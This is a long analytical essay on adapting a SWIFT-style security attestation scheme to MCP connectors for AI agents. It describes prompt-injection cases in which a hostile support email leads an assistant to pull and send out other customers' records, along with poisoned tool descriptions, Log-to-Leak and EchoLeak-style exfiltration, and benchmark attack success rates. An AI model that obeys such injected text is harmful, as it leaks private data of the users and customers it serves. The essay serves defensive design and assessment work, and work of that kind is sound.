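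Trend Micro, another security company, found 492 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet and that neither checked who was connecting nor encrypted the data. It later reported in *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* that the number of exposed servers had almost tripled within months, to somewhat fewer than 1,500 if measured from the same 492. Use of MCP was also growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show that publishers had become more careless.

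Maloyan and Namiot read 127 installation guides for MCP servers to study how a malicious connector could reach users. They attribute 34% of the opportunities they identified to names that closely resemble a known package, 28% to compromised dependencies, 23% to tutorials and documentation that lead users to malicious code, and 15% to poorly vetted marketplaces. These percentages are shares of possible routes for an attack, not of attacks that took place. In 73% of the guides, the instructions were to run code directly from GitHub, without checking that it was unaltered.

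The surveys show that weak security is common among public connectors, but they can't show how much harm it causes. A server open to anyone may hold a company's whole customer database or only public weather data. An index may list thousands of connectors that nobody uses, while a few connectors account for most known installs, so a flaw in one of those few could cause more harm than flaws in thousands of others.

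Counts of malicious packages have a similar problem. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an npm package that imitates the name of the official MCP server for the Postgres database. When installed, the package sends out the computer's name. This may be the first step of an attack or somebody's test of how many people install the wrong package. A count would give it the same weight as postmark-mcp, which copied every email.

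The number of installations doesn't show how much harm weak security causes either. For example, mcp-remote had hundreds of thousands of downloads and a severity score close to the maximum, but no known victims. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow a sample of connectors over time, compare thefts among those with and without a given flaw, and know what data each connector could reach.

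### Why prompt injection needs no breached member

An outsider can send a false SWIFT payment order in a bank's name only by taking over that bank's systems or getting help from someone inside. The network ties every message to a member, and text from elsewhere can't become a payment order. If all members kept intruders out, false orders would be very rare.

This does not hold for the online shop whose support assistant sent customer records to a stranger. Suppose the host maker, both connector publishers, the directory keeper and the shop all require a second factor at log-in, install updates promptly and isolate their important systems, and an assessor has confirmed that each attested to this truthfully. The stranger's email can still reach the model, and if the model follows it, the records leave the shop even though every participant is compliant.

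The thieves in Dhaka had to steal an operator's log-in before they could send valid orders, and SWIFT's controls are largely meant to prevent that theft. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal a log-in, because the host sends the calls with the employee's tokens.

Participants with weak security also endanger others more directly than weak banks do, since a thief inside one bank can't send orders in another bank's name. Maloyan and Namiot gave an attacker control of one connector and varied the total number the agent used. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only connector, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five, the attacker disrupted the work of other connectors in 72.4% of cases. These rates are for models from 2024, but a model still reads the output of all its connectors together. This is a reason to demand good security from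 every publisher, although a well-run inbox connector can deliver the same hostile text.

Supporters of an attestation scheme can reply that the host maker and the deploying organisation are participants too. Someone chose to connect a public inbox to a private database, and someone built a host that lets data pass between them. On this view, such a configuration is weak security, just as a password without a second factor is. The GitHub demonstration supports this reply. Invariant Labs says the problem has to be solved at the level of the whole agent system, which the host maker and the user control, and proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule the demonstration account lacked. EchoLeak also supports the reply, because Microsoft treated the problem as a vulnerability in its own product and fixed it without any change by its customers.

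Publishers share some of the responsibility. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists six mistakes that developers make when they build connectors, including letting the model send messages to any recipient and relying on the agent to refuse dangerous inputs that the server could have checked. In 2,579 tests with four models and three kinds of attack, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks hidden in images succeeded most often, at 38.7%. After Hao and Tan improved the connectors, an automated check found 16 weaknesses, down from 27.

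The reply is sound within its limits, but it makes the baseline much harder to write and check. An assessor can check whether a bank's operators log in with a second factor. Hao and Tan could find four of their six mistakes by inspecting a connector. The other two, passing one tool's output to another and letting text in an image steer a call, showed up only in records of the agent at work. A shop could configure each connector correctly and still have a dangerous combination, perhaps only after an employee adds a third connector.

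Good configuration also disrupts work more than a second factor does. Support staff need both the inbox and the customer database. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, completely blocking data from passing between connectors left many tasks unfinished and still didn't stop every attack. Microsoft's repair closed the route EchoLeak had used but didn't fix the general weakness, and another company's agent had to be repaired against ShadowLeak that same summer.

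Under this reply, most of the duty to attest would also shift from the publishers, who write the connectors, to the companies that make hosts and to every organisation that links an agent to its data. If the baseline covered only log-ins, networks and updates, they could all comply and the stranger would still receive the records. To address prompt injection, the baseline would need rules on what an agent may read, which data it may combine and where it may send the result.

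## Which controls could participants attest to?

Premise 2 of the argument for copying SWIFT's scheme is that a short list of controls would stop much of the harm. Existing guidance supplies many controls against stolen tokens, software flaws and malicious connectors. Prompt injection is harder, because no participant can truthfully declare that its model will never follow hostile text. But a participant can declare what its agent can do if the model does follow such text, and an assessor can check the settings.

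### What existing guidance covers

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* separates what developers must do from what they should do, so an assessor can turn many of its rules into yes-or-no questions. For example, a connector must reject any token that an authorization server did not issue for it, and a host must not use shell commands to open a log-in page. The second rule would have prevented the flaw in mcp-remote. The guidance mostly covers log-ins, tokens and programs on the user's machine, and contains little about hostile text.

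OWASP is an open community best known for its lists of common software security risks. Its list for MCP was still in beta in November 2026. Seven of the ten risks on it are familiar from other software: exposed tokens, permissions that grow over time, compromised dependencies, command injection, weak log-ins, missing logs, and connectors that staff set up without approval. The other three are poisoned tools, prompt injection, and sharing too much context, which all concern what the model reads.

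OWASP's February 2026 guide to building secure MCP servers goes beyond listing risks and comes closer to a list of controls. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, it calls for containers that isolate sessions and forbids connectors from passing tokens on. The guide ends with a checklist called the "MCP Security Minimum Bar". FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* tells users to mark each item pass or fail and to count a partly implemented control as a fail. Banks similarly have to say whether they comply with each SWIFT control.

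OWASP (2026) has also revised its list of risks for applications built on language models, this time comparing experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limiting what it can access, decide and do.

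Other standards already provide for outside checks. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). One of its mandatory controls, in the version on myctrl.tools, requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. They look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives procedures for auditing organisations that use AI services made by others, as the online shop does. Its first control is about having an approved and up-to-date audit policy. A company could meet that control with good paperwork even if its agent had access to every customer's record.

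The US standards agency NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Metere picks out those that apply to connectors: least privilege, control over data moving between levels of sensitivity, and a record of access decisions. Metere argues that a company can't meet any of these unless its host can identify each connector and the tools it may offer. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is less useful here because it deals with governance and, as Shen and colleagues note, does not list operational threats.

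### A candidate baseline

The tables below combine this guidance with lessons from the known thefts. "Synthesis" marks a control put together here from several sources, and all the time limits are proposals too.

**Host makers**

| Control | Basis | Evidence for the assessor | Can a machine test it? | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the full start command and ask the user before a one-click installation of a local connector | MCP requires it | Recording of a test installation with a very long command | Yes | Malicious connector |
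| Run local connectors in a sandbox | MCP recommends it | Sandbox settings; a failed attempt to read a forbidden file | Yes | Malicious connector, tampered release |
| Open log-in addresses without shell commands | MCP requires it | Results of tests with malicious addresses | Yes | Flaw in connector software |
| Pin tool definitions and suspend any tool whose definition changes | Synthesis | Stored hashes; a blocked call after a test change | Yes | Malicious connector, tampered release |
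| Enforce data-flow limits and approvals in code, outside the model | Synthesis | The rules; results of test calls that break them | Yes, rule by rule | Hostile text |
| Log every call, approval and refusal | Synthesis | A log that matches a series of test calls | Yes | All, but only after the event |

A sandbox limits a program to the files and network addresses that someone has allowed. MCP's guidance only recommends sandboxing, but the baseline should require it. A sandbox could have kept the fake cryptocurrency connectors away from the clipboard and the user's files. The guidance does require hosts to show the full start command, so an attacker can't hide the harmful part at the end of a long line.

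The host has to compare pinned definitions in code, because models are bad at noticing changes. Metere cites tests in which models with permissive instructions completely failed to notice that a connector had presented a harmless tool and then altered it. The host should also reject rollbacks to an earlier definition. Acharya and Gupta list rollbacks as an attack, since an old version may contain a flaw that the publisher has already fixed.

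**Connector publishers**

| Control | Basis | Evidence for the assessor | Can a machine test it? | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only tokens issued for this connector, and never pass them on | MCP requires it | Result of a call with another service's token | Yes, except for passing on | Stolen tokens |
| Offer narrow permissions and start with the lowest | MCP recommends it | Sample of issued tokens; a refused call outside their scope | Yes | Stolen tokens, hostile text |
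| Let access tokens expire within an hour | Synthesis | Sample of issued tokens | Yes | Stolen tokens |
| Keep stored credentials in a separate system that records each use | Synthesis | System design; access records | Partly | Stolen tokens |
| Require a second factor and a second person's approval for each release | Synthesis | Account settings; records of recent releases | Partly | Tampered release |
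| Fix serious flaws within 14 days | Synthesis | Dates of reports and fixes | Partly | Flaw in connector software |
| Tell customers of a theft or an exploited flaw within 24 hours | Synthesis | Contact list; record of a practice run | No | Stolen tokens, flaw in connector software |

An assessor should check the permissions on the tokens themselves as well as the publisher's policy. MCP's guidance recommends that a connector begin with low-risk permissions, such as reading, and request more when the agent first needs them. But if the connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs at the start, the host requests every permission the connector lists. A publisher with a sensible policy may therefore still receive tokens that allow everything on the list, including permissions the connector doesn't yet need. Tying a token to one connector also requires a feature that, according to Model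 Context Protocol (2026), the authorization server may not support.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage if a token leaks, for example through a log file. They do less against a thief like the one at Drift. A service that works while its customers are away usually stores a longer-lived credential to obtain new access tokens, and a thief who steals that credential can obtain them too. Publishers of such services therefore also need the separate credential store.

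Some publishers already have to report incidents quickly. Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (SaltyCloud, 2026). They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days. These reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency and national response teams, but the shop needs to hear directly so that it can revoke its tokens. Participants would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. In a recommendation to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC proposed a minimum set of categories for incidents and near misses that all countries could use.

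**Directory keepers**

| Control | Basis | Evidence for the assessor | Can a machine test it? | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that each publisher controls the name and web domain it uses | Synthesis | Records for a sample of listings | Yes | Malicious connector |
| Review a connector again when its tools or permissions change | Synthesis | Dates of changes and reviews | Partly | Malicious connector, tampered release |
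| Remove a harmful connector and alert hosts within a day | Synthesis | Practice run with a test listing | Yes | Malicious connector |

The last control includes an alert because removal alone doesn't stop copies that users have already installed, as with postmark-mcp.

**Deploying organisations**

| Control | Basis | Evidence for the assessor | Can a machine test it? | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
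| Block every connector and tool that is not on an approved list | Synthesis | Gateway rules; a refused test call | Yes | Malicious connector |
| Give the agent only the records its current task needs | Synthesis | A refused test query for another customer | Yes | Hostile text, stolen tokens |
| Restrict outgoing traffic and messages to approved destinations | Synthesis | Network and mail rules; a refused test message | Yes | Hostile text, malicious connector |
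| Have a person approve consequential actions | Synthesis; MCP recommends that users can refuse any call | Settings; records of approvals and refusals | Partly | Hostile text |
| Never combine private data, untrusted text and outbound communication in an unsupervised session | Synthesis, based on Willison's "lethal trifecta" | Labelled list of connectors; session logs | Partly | Hostile text |
| Have outsiders test tool calls every three months | AIUC-1 | The testers' report | No | Hostile text |

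AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that some companies keep their list of approved tools only as a document, so their agents still find and use tools that nobody has reviewed. An assessor should therefore try to call an unlisted tool, which takes minutes and shows more than reading the document would. Metere's Gmail integration enforces its list in code and allows only tools for reading messages and writing drafts.

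Approval is the hardest of these controls to check. The logs can show that an employee clicked "approve" but not that they read the request. If staff approve every request within two seconds, they are probably not reading them. A company could occasionally insert a harmless fake request that staff ought to refuse and count how many refuse it, as many firms already do with fake phishing emails.

The baseline has 22 controls, four fewer than SWIFT's current mandatory list, and no single kind of participant has to meet more than seven. It contains at least one control that might have helped against the break-ins and malicious connectors described so far. Better protection of code accounts and stored credentials could have hindered the Drift thief, and a check of the publisher's identity could have exposed postmark-mcp. This partly supports premise 2, but it's easy to write a list that fits known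 cases. A better test would be to freeze the list now and count how many of next year's thefts it would have stopped.

### Why "resists prompt injection" cannot be a control

For prompt injection, a host maker can only report how often certain attacks succeeded in a certain test. It can't give a yes-or-no answer, as a bank can about whether its operators need a second factor to log in, because the result depends on the model, the task, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

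Test results differ a great deal. Prediction Guard, which sells controls for AI systems, cites AutoDojo, a benchmark in which attacks adapted to the filters they faced. These attacks succeeded 28% of the time overall and 64% of the time on "action-open" tasks, apparently those where the agent has to work out for itself what to do. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the highest average attack success rate was 84.3%. Acharya and Gupta cite a third, MCPTox, which used 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Its poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that is long out of date. Hao and Tan's 31.9% came from yet another set of models and attacks. The shop can't use any of these figures to predict how its own assistant would do.

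The AutoDojo results are the most relevant to the shop because the attacks changed in response to the defence. A host maker that tests its product against a fixed collection of hostile texts learns only how well the product handles those texts. An attacker can get the same product, try different wordings until one works, and send only that one to the shop. The request "work through the new tickets" also seems to fit AutoDojo's "action-open" category.

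Even a very low success rate wouldn't justify answering "yes". If each hostile email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. Sending them costs almost nothing, and the shop can't close its support address. The scheme could set a limit on the success rate, say 0.1%, but participants would then choose tests they could pass, and the result might no longer apply after the next model update.

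A connector publisher is in an even worse position because it doesn't know which models will read its output. It can attest that it removes known hostile patterns, but not that every host's model will ignore any it misses.

Participants could, however, attest that they had carried out a test, which is how the AIUC-1 control works. Its report must describe the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope of the tests, the results and any repairs. A company can apparently satisfy the control even if some attacks succeeded, as long as it documents them and follows up. Counterparties would therefore need to read the results, because a "compliant" status alone would show only that testing had taken place.

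### Design rules that an assessor can check

Design rules limit what can happen after the model has been deceived. The most useful one, which follows from Willison's "lethal trifecta", allows an unsupervised session to combine at most two of private data, untrusted text and outbound communication. To check it, an assessor lists the connectors available to each agent and labels every tool with which of the three it supplies. A program can then flag any session that has all three.

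The labelling takes judgement. GitHub's connector alone supplies all three parts, and a tool that seems only to read web pages can also send data out, as in the ShadowLeak attack. Acharya and Gupta describe the Log-to-Leak attack, in which a malicious tool gets the agent to send private data to a logging tool whose logs the attacker can read. A cautious baseline would therefore treat every tool as supplying all three parts until someone shows otherwise.

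More tools now need this care. A study of about 177,000 MCP tools, which Acharya and Gupta cite, found that the share that can change something outside the agent, such as by sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

A stricter design keeps data and control apart, as databases do. When the employee asks whether the customer in ticket 4471 has had a refund, the host works in this order:

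1. A model that sees only the employee's question writes a plan: read the ticket, take the sender's address, look up that customer, report the refund.
2. The host fixes the plan, so nothing that the agent reads later can add a step.
3. If someone has to interpret the ticket's text, a second model does so. It cannot call tools, and it can return only the value the plan needs, such as an order number.
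4. The host remembers where each value came from and checks this before it uses the value in a call. A rule might say, for example, that text from a ticket may never decide who receives an email.

The stranger's email might still cause the second model to return a wrong order number, but it couldn't make the host look up other customers. An assessor can test this by running the same task with an ordinary ticket and then with one that contains hostile instructions, and comparing the calls. If the tools, their order and the recipients match, the separation held in that test. A machine can repeat the comparison thousands of times. Unlike a test of the model's judgement, this one checks whether code enforces a rule, so a single failure points to a fault the host maker can fix.

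Both rules make agents less useful. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, agents completed about a third fewer tasks when the host blocked all transfers of data between connectors. Newer models may do better, but they can't complete a task if the host refuses a necessary step. A fixed plan also works badly when the task depends on what the ticket says. A customer might ask the shop to cancel one order, change the address on another and resend an invoice, and no plan written before the agent read the ticket would include all of that.

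The shop could avoid this by offering a few fixed procedures, such as checking a refund or changing an address, and letting an employee choose between them. This would handle routine tickets safely. Unusual ones would take longer, and the shop would lose some of the flexibility it bought the assistant for.

Acharya and Gupta propose combining several defences, including limiting permissions, signing tools and tracking data flows. They calculate that the combination would cover 91% of the attack types on their list, far more than any single existing defence, but this figure is theoretical.

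### The support inbox under the baseline

Suppose every participant in the shop's case meets the baseline. The stranger sends the same email as before.

1. **The email arrives.** No control stops it, because the shop wants strangers to be able to write in.
2. **The assistant reads it.** No control reliably prevents the model from taking the hostile text for an instruction, and this time it does.
3. **The model requests other customers' records.** A gateway between the assistant and the database allows a query only for the customer whose address matches the ticket's sender. It takes the address from the mail system, not from the model's request, and refuses the call. The theft fails here.
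4. **The model tries to send a reply.** If the shop had set up the gateway wrongly and the records had got through, the host would still show the employee the message and its recipient. An employee who read it would see several strangers' details and refuse.
5. **The log records the attempt.** The shop can see which records the model asked for and warn the connector's publisher and other customers.

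Limiting the agent to the records it needs is therefore the strongest control in this case, and human approval is the next strongest. The rule against the "lethal trifecta" would have led the shop to add one of these controls, because the original session had all three parts and nobody was supervising it.

A limit on destinations does not stop the thief if it lets the assistant reply to whoever wrote the ticket, because the thief wrote it. If the shop instead allows replies containing customer data only to the address on the customer's record, an attacker who forges the sender's address gains little, since the reply goes to the real customer.

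Most of the other controls make no difference to this theft. The tokens are valid, short-lived and meant for the right connector. The tool definitions have not changed since the shop approved them. Both connectors come from genuine publishers that the directory keeper has checked, and those publishers protect their releases and fix flaws promptly. A sandbox for local connectors would not help, because neither connector has to leave it to do harm.

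The effective controls would also delay some customers and add work for staff. Customers who write from a new address, or on behalf of a relative, would have to wait for an employee. If the shop handles 300 tickets a day and checking a reply takes 20 seconds, approval takes 100 minutes of staff time a day. The shop could reduce this by requiring approval only for replies that contain a customer's data.

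Premise 2 is true for connectors in a narrower form than for banks. A short list of controls can obstruct most of the known ways of breaking in. Even fewer controls matter against prompt injection, but host makers and deploying organisations are mainly responsible for them, and each organisation has to fit them to its own data and tasks. A central body could tell everyone to require a second factor, but it couldn't write the rule that ties a database query to a ticket's sender, because only the shop knows that its tickets work that way.

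### Renewal when the software changes

SWIFT's members attest once a year, and their payment systems change slowly enough that an assessor can sometimes rely on the previous year's work. A connector publisher with weekly releases would put out about 50 versions between annual attestations. The MCP guidance has also changed. It used to explain how to protect session identifiers, but the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, and the guidance now covers identifiers that connectors create themselves, such as a shopping cart number.

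The timetable for attestation could vary among the 22 controls. A yearly statement is reasonable for practices such as telling customers about incidents or requiring two people to approve a release. Statements about a particular connector should apply only to the version that somebody checked. A publisher could list the hashes of its tool definitions and the permissions each tool needs, and the statement would become void for any tool that no longer matched the list. Hosts that pin definitions already make this comparison, so they would detect a mismatch the next time they connected.

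If every change had this effect, though, correcting a spelling mistake would void the statement. Publishers would put off small improvements, and users would get so many warnings that they stopped reading them. A more workable rule would sort changes by what they allow:

- **New wording only:** the publisher signs a new statement itself, and a program checks that the tools, parameters and permissions are the same.
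- **A new tool, permission or outside address:** the statement is void until someone independent has looked at the change.
- **A new owner or signing key:** the whole attestation is void, including the parts about the organisation.
- **An urgent security fix:** the publisher may release it at once, but must renew the statement within a week.

All four rules are proposals. The first has a weakness, because attackers hide instructions in the wording. Hosts should therefore still show users what has changed, and an assessor should read a sample of the new texts.

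Independent reviewers should compare each new version of a tool with the last version that an independent reviewer checked, not just the previous one. Acharya and Gupta describe publishers that expand a tool's powers a little at a time, so that every step looks minor. A reviewer who saw only the latest step could approve ten in a row without noticing how much the tool had changed.

Hashes of tool definitions also miss changes in a tool's behaviour, like those in the ProbeID experiment. For connectors that run on the publisher's servers, the scheme would need repeated tests of that behaviour, or remote attestation of the code where the publisher's hardware supports it.

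A deploying organisation can make its own statement untrue without installing new software. If an employee connects a shared calendar to a small shop's assistant, the shop's statement about which parts a session combines is no longer true, and outsiders may gain a new way to put text in front of the model. The shop won't call an assessor for this, but the host already tracks which connectors are active. It could check the new combination when the employee adds the calendar, and keep the calendar switched off until the shop has limited what the assistant can read or send.

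## How often are attestations false?

Even a well-chosen list of controls protects nobody if participants claim controls they don't have. Premise 3 of the argument for copying SWIFT's scheme is that attestations are mostly true, or that checking makes them so. SWIFT's figures can't show whether this is true, because they record only what users and their assessors declared. In other fields, researchers and government auditors have compared such statements with the facts and often found large gaps. A randomised trial in India showed that changing who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditors can prevent most false reports.

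Most of these studies can't distinguish honest mistakes from lies, but a false statement poses the same risk to a counterparty that relies on it in either case.

### Defence contractors

Many US defence contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but still needs protection. If they keep it on their own networks, they sign contracts with a clause that commits them to meeting all 110 requirements of the security standard NIST SP 800-171.

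The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) checked whether contractors kept that promise. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or who kept no such information on their own systems. They found deficiencies at all nine that remained. They also revisited a tenth contractor from an earlier audit. The failings included log-ins without a second factor, weak passwords, unfixed known flaws, and staff with more access than their jobs required. The controls involved are ordinary and much like those on SWIFT's list.

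The nine-out-of-nine result doesn't give a rate for all contractors, because the auditors did not draw a statistical sample. The promise is also easy to break. A contractor with a 99% chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, independently of the others, would have only a 33% chance of meeting them all. Two thirds of such contractors would be making a false statement, despite meeting nearly every requirement. The candidate baseline for connectors requires each participant to meet at most seven controls, and at the same 99% rate, 93% could truthfully declare all seven. A shorter list therefore makes attestations more accurate as well as cheaper.

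Another Inspector General report found that contractors doing military research were failing to protect the same kind of information, according to Inside Defense.

The 2019 auditors also found that the department's own contracting offices had no process for checking a contractor's security before or after awarding a contract. Some offices did not know which contractors held protected information. The auditors recommended checks before each award and at least once a year afterwards.

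The department has since built such checks into its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that makes a contractor's security status a condition of many contracts. According to SecurityWeek, a Level 2 contractor must meet all 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and either the contractor or an accredited outside firm does the assessment. Level 3 adds 24 stricter requirements, and government assessors do the assessment every three years. The department has little faith in self-assessment at Level 2. It expected about 37% of its suppliers to need that level, 35% with an outside assessment and only 2% with a self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

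Self-assessments began in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to begin a year later. But the department suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026 while it reviewed the programme, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap* also notes the pause. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements in the meantime, but outside assessments are on hold, so many of them could still win new contracts without an outside check seven years after the audit.

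### Payment-card certificates

Outside checks help only if they are good. Every shop that accepts payment cards must comply with a security standard, PCI DSS, and prove this to the bank that handles its card payments. Large ones need an audit on their premises. Most online shops fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote scan of their website every three months.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans used to certify online shops. They built a shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules require a shop to repair 26 of those before it can get a certificate. The researchers ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the industry's Security Standards Council. After each scan they repaired only what the service demanded, then ordered another, until the shop passed.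 This showed the lowest standard each service would certify.

| Service | Approved by the council | Price per year | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because one uses the other's scanning system, though their prices differ greatly. The $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one, so a high price did not guarantee a strict test.

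The services missed some flaws. None noticed that the shop sent sensitive data without encryption, or that an attacker could run commands on its database by typing them into the log-in form. In other cases, a service found a flaw but passed the shop anyway. All six saw that the database was open to the internet, which the council's guide treats as an automatic failure, but four did not require the shop to fix it.

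A shop with such a certificate may sincerely believe that it is secure. A connector publisher that relies on an automated scan could make the same mistake. Aun and colleagues found that disguised code can easily get past such scans.

In May 2019 the researchers also examined 1,203 real shops with a tool that looked for 17 of the flaws without disturbing the sites. Of these shops, 86% had at least one flaw that should have cost them their certificate, and 43% had two or more. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the shops held certificates, because banks require them, but did not confirm it. One flaw accounts for much of the total, since 63% of the shops loaded scripts from other websites without checking them for tampering. Fewer shops had the more dangerous flaws. About 14% did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, 9% ran remote-access software with known flaws, and 5% left a database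 port open to the internet.

The questionnaire is harder to check than the website. The longest version has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them. For the rest, the bank has to trust the shop's honesty and competence. Connectors are easier to check because a machine could test about 14 of the 22 controls in the candidate baseline, although many of those tests would need the participant's cooperation.

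Rahaman and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly financial, because a scanning service that fails many shops may lose them to a more lenient one. The council can counter this to some extent, since it tests scanning services before approving them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing its test site so that services can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes services after complaints from their customers.

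### Why careless firms may want certificates most

If certificates are easy to get, the firms that apply may be worse than those that don't. Economists call this adverse selection. In insurance, for example, bad drivers have more reason than good ones to buy extra cover, and the insurer can't tell them apart.

Suppose a directory lists 1,000 connectors, 900 from careful publishers and 100 from careless ones. Any publisher can earn a "security attested" badge by ticking a few boxes. Many careful publishers are well known and don't need it, so only 30% of them apply, which makes 270. The careless ones are short of trust, and 60% apply, which makes 60. Users would then see:

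| | Careful | Careless | Share careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the badge, no checks | 270 | 60 | 18% |
| Without the badge | 630 | 40 | 6% |

A user who picks a connector with the badge is three times as likely to get a careless publisher as one who picks a connector without it. If the same publishers apply but an assessor examines them all and rejects 80% of the careless ones, only 12 careless publishers keep the badge. They make up 4% of the publishers with the badge, while 12% of those without it are careless, so the badge now helps users avoid careless publishers.

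In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, were more likely to be rated untrustworthy than sites without one. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, an automated service that signed up on websites to see how much junk mail followed and installed their downloads to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

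TRUSTe's membership may also have got worse over time. SiteAdvisor rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, but it gave that rating to 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006. Edelman had only current ratings, so the comparison assumes that the untrustworthy sites had always been untrustworthy. A plausible explanation is that reputable founders gave the seal a good name, which less reputable companies then wanted to use.

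TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to rate sites too harshly. It added that some of the worst examples had left the programme. The first objection is partly fair, because TRUSTe's rules did not forbid spyware or heavy mailing. A site could therefore keep its promise to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so the 5.4% measures how little assurance the seal gave users rather than how many members lied. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

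The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised, and approved a final settlement in 2015 (FTC (2015)). TRUSTe paid $200,000, and its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* reports that TRUSTe put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total. If that is right, the missed reviews can't be the main reason that users learned so little from the seal.

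BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the US Better Business Bureaus, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the programme evaluated each in detail. Only three of its 287 members in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, though with so few cases the difference from other sites could be due to chance. Its strictness also limited how many sites it covered. The programme had issued only 631 seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones.

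When everyone must attest, as SWIFT requires, careless participants can't be over-represented among those that do. But the attestations still aren't informative if nobody checks them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 publishers are careful and 100 are careless. If all of them must attest, they all get the badge, and it doesn't help users tell which are careless. Optional schemes for connectors, such as a badge in a directory, have a worse problem because they can attract careless publishers disproportionately.

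### What plugin developers disclose

The closest evidence for connectors comes from a study of GPT Actions. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build, and an Action lets a GPT call an outside service, much as a connector does. OpenAI required every Action to have a privacy policy but warned that it might not review what developers published.

Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them in May 2024. Each Action has a specification that tells the model which data to send, such as an email address or a location. A language model sorted these descriptions into types of data. It then extracted the sentences about data collection from the Action's privacy policy and judged whether they covered each type:

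- **Clear:** the policy names the data.
- **Vague:** the policy covers the data only in general terms.
- **Omitted:** the policy does not mention the data.
- **Ambiguous:** the policy contradicts itself.
- **Incorrect:** the policy denies collecting the data.

One Action, for instance, asked for the user's fitness level while its policy denied collecting personal information.

Only 5.8% of Actions had a privacy policy that covered all the data they collected, and some of those policies were vague. About half disclosed more than half of the data they collected. Omission was by far the most common fault. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research found that the privacy policies of virtual-reality apps also omitted most data collection.

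The 5.8% is probably too low. Two people checked the method on 113 Actions and found that about 13% of the mismatches it reported were mistakes. For example, it sometimes failed to match "gender" in a specification with "sex" in a policy. A single mistake like this removes an Action from the fully consistent group, and an Action with ten types of data gives the method ten chances to make one. These errors therefore affect the share of consistent Actions more than the judgements on single types. Even so, there are too few of them for the true share to be a large majority.

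Many developers seem to have filled in the required policy field without much thought. A policy could be downloaded for 94% of Actions, but more than a third of the policies appeared more than once. Of the most frequent duplicates, a third were the policy of another service, such as GitHub or Google, and over a quarter were empty. In a few cases, the file provided as a policy was just an invisible tracking pixel. Nearly 2% of GPTs also contained a sample Action from OpenAI's instructions that served no purpose there, which suggests that their makers had little experience with software.

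*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) also found that Actions' data collection was typically not something that users learned about in advance.

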